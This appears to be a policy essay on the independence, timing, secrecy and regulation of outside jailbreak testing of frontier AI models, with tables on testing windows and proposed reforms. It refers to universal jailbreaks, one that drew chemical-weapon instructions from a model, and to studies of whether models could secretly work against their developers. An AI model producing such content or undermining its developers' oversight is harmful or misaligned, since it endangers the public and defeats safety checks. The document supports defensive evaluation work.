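| Payment deadlines | The developer acknowledges a report within three working days, grades it within 14 days and pays within 30 days of grading, even if it has no fix. If it misses the grading deadline for a jailbreak that works, it pays the lowest award at once and any remainder after grading. |

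## Access, secrecy and independence

A developer that hires testers before a launch pays for findings that could delay its own product. It usually chooses the testers, sets their time and scope, grades their findings and decides what to publish. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, says that under standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

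Developers also have reason to want accurate results, since a jailbreak that testers miss may turn up in public soon after launch. Some publish unfavorable findings, as OpenAI did when its system card for GPT-5.6 reported universal jailbreaks. But even an honest developer can get a reassuring result for a vulnerable model through ordinary decisions about schedules and contracts.

### Cheap ways to a clean result

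Suppose a good team takes 40 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak in a particular model, with the same chance of success in every hour, and testers cost $300 an hour. These figures are invented. The model is equally weak in every row of the table.

| Terms of the test | Cost | Chance that the developer has a clean result to publish |
|---|---|---|
| A good team works for 160 hours | $48,000 | 2% |
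| The same team works for 24 hours | $7,200 | 55% |
| A team half as fast works for 24 hours | $7,200 | 74% |
| Four good teams work for 24 hours each, and the developer publishes only clean results | $28,800 | 96% |

The last arrangement costs less than the first and almost always produces a result to put in a system card. If all four teams could publish their own results, the chance that none of them reported a jailbreak would be 9%, so a tester's right to publish may matter more than who pays her.

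The developer can also narrow the scope, for example by leaving out long conversations or agents with tools, or grade strictly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to findings from FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, but dispute their severity, decide alone when to make repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Testers who hope for another contract have a reason not to argue. Gleave knows the process firsthand, but FAR.AI would benefit from more demand for outside testing.

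A reader of a system card can look for the following details.

| Developer's choice | Easy way to a clean result | What the system card should state |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Hire a team that rarely breaks anything | Who chose and paid the team, and how often it breaks comparable models |
| Time | Give access a few days before launch | The dates of access and the hours people worked |
| Version | Test stricter safeguards than customers will get | Which model and safeguards the team tested, and what changed afterwards |
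| Scope | Leave out the hardest subjects or the riskiest tools | What the team was not allowed to test or had no time for |
| Grading | Count only complete success | The criteria, when the developer set them, near misses and disputed grades |
| Publication | Leave out bad results | Every outside test the developer commissioned, including unfinished ones |

The last item is the hardest for readers to check, because they can't tell that a test is missing unless the testers are free to mention it.

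### How long outside testers get

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the access times that developers and testers have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen checked only some of it, so anyone relying on a particular figure should look it up in the original system card. Many of these tests measured what a model could do, not how well its safeguards resisted jailbreaks.

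| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Reported time before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Invited red teamers | About two and a half months, inferred from dates |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week |
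| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before launch, three weeks of evaluation |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access seven days before launch, under a week to evaluate |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
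| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 and o4-mini may describe the same period, since 15 working days make three weeks. The table can't show whether access is getting shorter, because it mixes different kinds of test and leaves out every model without a disclosed duration.

Testers can have access to a model for longer than they spend testing it. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5, which included at least two or three days of red teaming. Testers may also have had a different version of the model from the one customers got. METR evaluated an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 (a version saved partway through development), and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5.

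A short testing period sometimes produces no result. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before launch, and a second one two days later. It expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card. Otherwise, readers might have assumed that Apollo had found no problems.

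The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (European Commission, 2025) gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Of the models in the table launched since the start of 2025, only GPT-5 was available to an outside tester that long before launch, though METR's evaluation of it took three weeks.

Developers have a commercial reason to resist longer testing windows. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, so a four-week test of the finished model would have taken up 38% of the time between the two releases. At the hypothetical $50,000 a day from the worked budget, four weeks of delay would cost $1.4 million. Testing an earlier checkpoint avoids most of the delay, but the results may not apply to the final version. A sensible compromise is to give outsiders four weeks with a late checkpoint to build and debug their tests, and then several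 more days to repeat the most important ones on the model the developer intends to release.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

An NDA helps keep attackers from learning about a jailbreak while it still works. The NDAs for the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties also apply after the developer fixes the problem, so customers and officials may never learn how weak a safeguard was or how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's terms as covering "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" unless the company consents to disclosure. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

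An NDA can also prevent a tester from warning other developers. Suppose a jailbreak works on three companies' models, and attackers have a 10% chance each month of finding it independently (an invented figure). If the tester can tell only the first company and the other two models stay vulnerable for a year, attackers have a 72% chance of finding the jailbreak in that time. If the tester can tell all three companies and they fix their models within a month, the chance of attackers finding it first is 10%. Telling two more companies makes a leak more likely, but a leak would have to be almost 70% likely to cancel the benefit to those two companies.

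The developer that receives the report may still pass it on. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want those companies to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it.

Secrecy may also deter good testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that reactions on the forum Hacker News to OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 were largely critical, and that one user with relevant interests thought an NDA was a lot to ask. Forum comments are weak evidence of how many people stay away, but a bounty depends on attracting people the developer doesn't already know.

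People outside the bounties often have nowhere to report a jailbreak. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products for jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a method of attack.

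They suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to the silence, citing legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of known risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. That would give a developer a reason not to acknowledge a report. But an overworked safety team could also fail to reply, and one unanswered email isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

After the suspension of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic opened an unpaid channel for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking with that model. Anyone can use it without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. This makes it harder to argue that the stricter terms for biology are necessary, although a leaked biology jailbreak could do irreversible damage.

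### Proposals for safer reporting

Testing a model for jailbreaks usually breaks its terms of use, so a researcher who reports one is admitting to a violation. Software companies' promises not to sue may not help her, because many of their policies exclude jailbreaks. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed that AI developers offer a "safe harbour" that combines a legal promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith with a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for it, because a suspended account ends the research even without a lawsuit.

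In 2025 Longpre and another group of co-authors also proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone it affects. The FLARE-AI reporting form puts part of this into practice, since it can send reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair and disclosure of software flaws since 1988.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposals overlap with these but focus on jailbreaks. The table lists the main reforms alongside objections a cautious developer could reasonably make.

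| Reform | Proposed by | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| NDAs that permit a general account after a fix or a fixed waiting period | Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Fixes are often partial, so even a general account may help attackers find a variant |
| A public rubric for severity, with appeals to an independent expert | Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Testers may write answers to suit the rubric |
| Reporting channels open all year for many kinds of harm | Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Machine-written reports could overwhelm the staff |
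| Protection from lawsuits and account suspensions | Longpre and co-authors | Attackers could pose as researchers |
| Reports that reach every affected developer | Both | Each extra recipient could leak the method |

The first objection is stronger for AI than for software. If a developer has blocked only 90% of a failure class, a description of that class could help an attacker find the remaining 10%. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential indefinitely. A tester could still disclose that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the developer took to respond, which is most of what a customer needs to know.

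Google's more basic objection is that problems with a model's content require long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both claims can be true, since a quick filter may stop one class while the underlying weakness remains. But slow repairs don't justify having no channel for reports, because a company can accept a report and say how long the repair will take.

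In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports from vetted submitters, grade them by one standard, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a temporary embargo. Afterwards it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund supported by the developers, and release statistics on how quickly each model was fixed.

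A clearinghouse would be a tempting target because it would hold many working jailbreaks. It couldn't force a developer to repair anything unless a law gave it that power, but its statistics would make slow repairs visible.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

The simplest remedy is a published conflict-of-interest rule. The Code of Practice defines an independent external evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and whose contracts and conflict-of-interest policies leave it free to reach its own conclusions. The definition gives no threshold for financial dependence. A testing firm that earned 60% of its income from one developer would presumably fail, but it is less clear whether one that earned 10% would.

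A tester can have a conflict of interest without depending on the developer. More than 70 experts from Microsoft's red team worked on GPT-5, and miclchen points out that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft doesn't depend on OpenAI for its survival, but it has a stake in the model's success. Roles also overlap because qualified people are scarce. Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for OpenAI, sits on METR's board and belongs to the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act. He lists these positions beside the essay, which lets readers judge for themselves. Banning every such overlap might leave few people to do the work.

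A proposal published in Tech Policy Press would have the leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Philanthropy has covered some of the cost of independent assessments, but according to the proposal it is unpredictable and insufficient. If ten major models a year each needed a $1 million campaign, about the earlier rough guess for a serious one, five companies splitting the cost equally would each pay $2 million a year. If the fund also assigned the testers, they would not have to please a particular developer to get their next job.

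The proposal suggests that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the first money. Because AI developers founded the Forum, the fund would need a board that they don't control. Developers would also still decide when testers could see an unreleased model, and if they gave access three weeks late, more funding wouldn't restore the lost testing time.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company, which makes it harder for the developer to show them only what it chooses. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four organizations may get model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on the evaluation. OpenAI says the work supports its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord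 on Super Intelligence.

Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models as they train. None of these assignments is a search for jailbreaks, so they don't replace red teaming of the finished safeguards.

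Embedding evaluators at a developer takes up staff time and exposes the developer's secrets. It also makes the evaluators depend on the company's goodwill for access, and working in its office may lead them to adopt its assumptions. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. To be useful to outsiders, an embedded evaluator needs a contract that lets it publish critical conclusions without the developer's approval.

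The most thorough change is to have someone other than the developer choose the testers. A government agency could do it, but governments have their own interests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* notes that the American centre, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

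CAISI has no permanent head and a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Its entire budget would pay for about ten red-teaming campaigns at $1 million each. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its evaluations.

A foreign agency can lose access for political reasons. The American government asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that the government had withdrawn the request.

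The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors for the government's classified tests of hacking ability. At present the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money, and they already have secure facilities. The extra step would take time, and the centres would still depend on the government that sponsors them.

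| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Published conflict-of-interest rules | Little money, but fewer eligible testers | The developer still pays and chooses |
| Pooled fund | Regular contributions and a board to run the fund | Developers still control access, and may control the board |
| Embedded evaluators | Staff time and exposure of secrets | Evaluators depend on the company's goodwill |
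| Testers chosen by government or a research centre | Public money and possible delay | Political pressure, classified results and limited capacity |

A developer could immediately adopt the first remedy and give testers the right to publish after a fixed delay. The pooled fund would do more to change testers' incentives, but only if developers agreed beforehand on a minimum period of access and the fund assigned the testers.

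### What the rules require

As of December 2026, the EU's Code of Practice comes closest to setting a minimum effort. It applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the EU classes as posing "systemic risk". Developers that sign it promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models, in addition to running their own tests. The Frontier Model Forum's members have set themselves a looser standard. The forum's technical report (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes third-party assessments as something companies use "where appropriate" to complement internal work.

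The Code requires each evaluation team to have:

- enough time to design, debug, run and analyse its tests, with at least 20 business days given as an example of what is usually appropriate;
- enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, with no figure attached;
- enough staff and engineering support, again with no figure, and expertise such as a relevant doctorate or three years' relevant work;
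- suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate.

A developer is exempt from outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as an accepted reference model. The model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, so a much stronger new flagship should not qualify. The second is when the developer has searched early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could abuse this exemption by offering terms so poor that no qualified evaluator accepts them.

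The Code also covers testing after release. The text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, and forbids legal or technical retaliation against evaluators who follow certain rules. Developers can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. Many biology jailbreaks could fall under that exception. The protection is for evaluators, whom developers select using published criteria, so it does little for an outsider who finds a jailbreak.

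Signing the Code is optional, since a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for these models from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding access or ordering a recall.

American federal arrangements are voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), dated 2 June 2026, created a classified process for deciding which models have advanced hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that this part of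 the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The order's 30 days is about as long as the Code's 20 business days, which is a guide to the minimum time testers usually need. But the order's figure is a maximum for government access, so a review lasting one afternoon would be within the limit. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of gaps if major developers stay out, the definition of covered models is too narrow, or the review is too short to identify the risks.

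Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported in August that the White House had completed the framework for these tests. A month later, the White House still hadn't released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't check what a participating developer had agreed to.

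Separate agreements between CAISI and major developers cover biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Congressional Research Service says that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to models before and after release but did not provide for public reporting of the tests.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to disclose how involved third-party evaluators were. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so.

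| Rule | Binding? | Minimum effort | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | On developers that sign | Outside evaluation unless exempt, with adequate time, staff and computing | A report to the EU's AI Office before release |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | None | Classified assessment |
| CAISSI's early agreements | Voluntary | None that the public can check | No provision for public reporting |
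| California's 2025 act | Yes, for the largest developers | None | Public summaries, including the role of outside evaluators |

Even the Code's 20 business days specify only calendar time. In that period, one full-time tester would supply about 160 hours of work, and a team of ten would supply 1,600. A minimum that regulators could check would have to specify the hours of skilled work and the model version tested, and require evidence that the team can break a model with known weaknesses.
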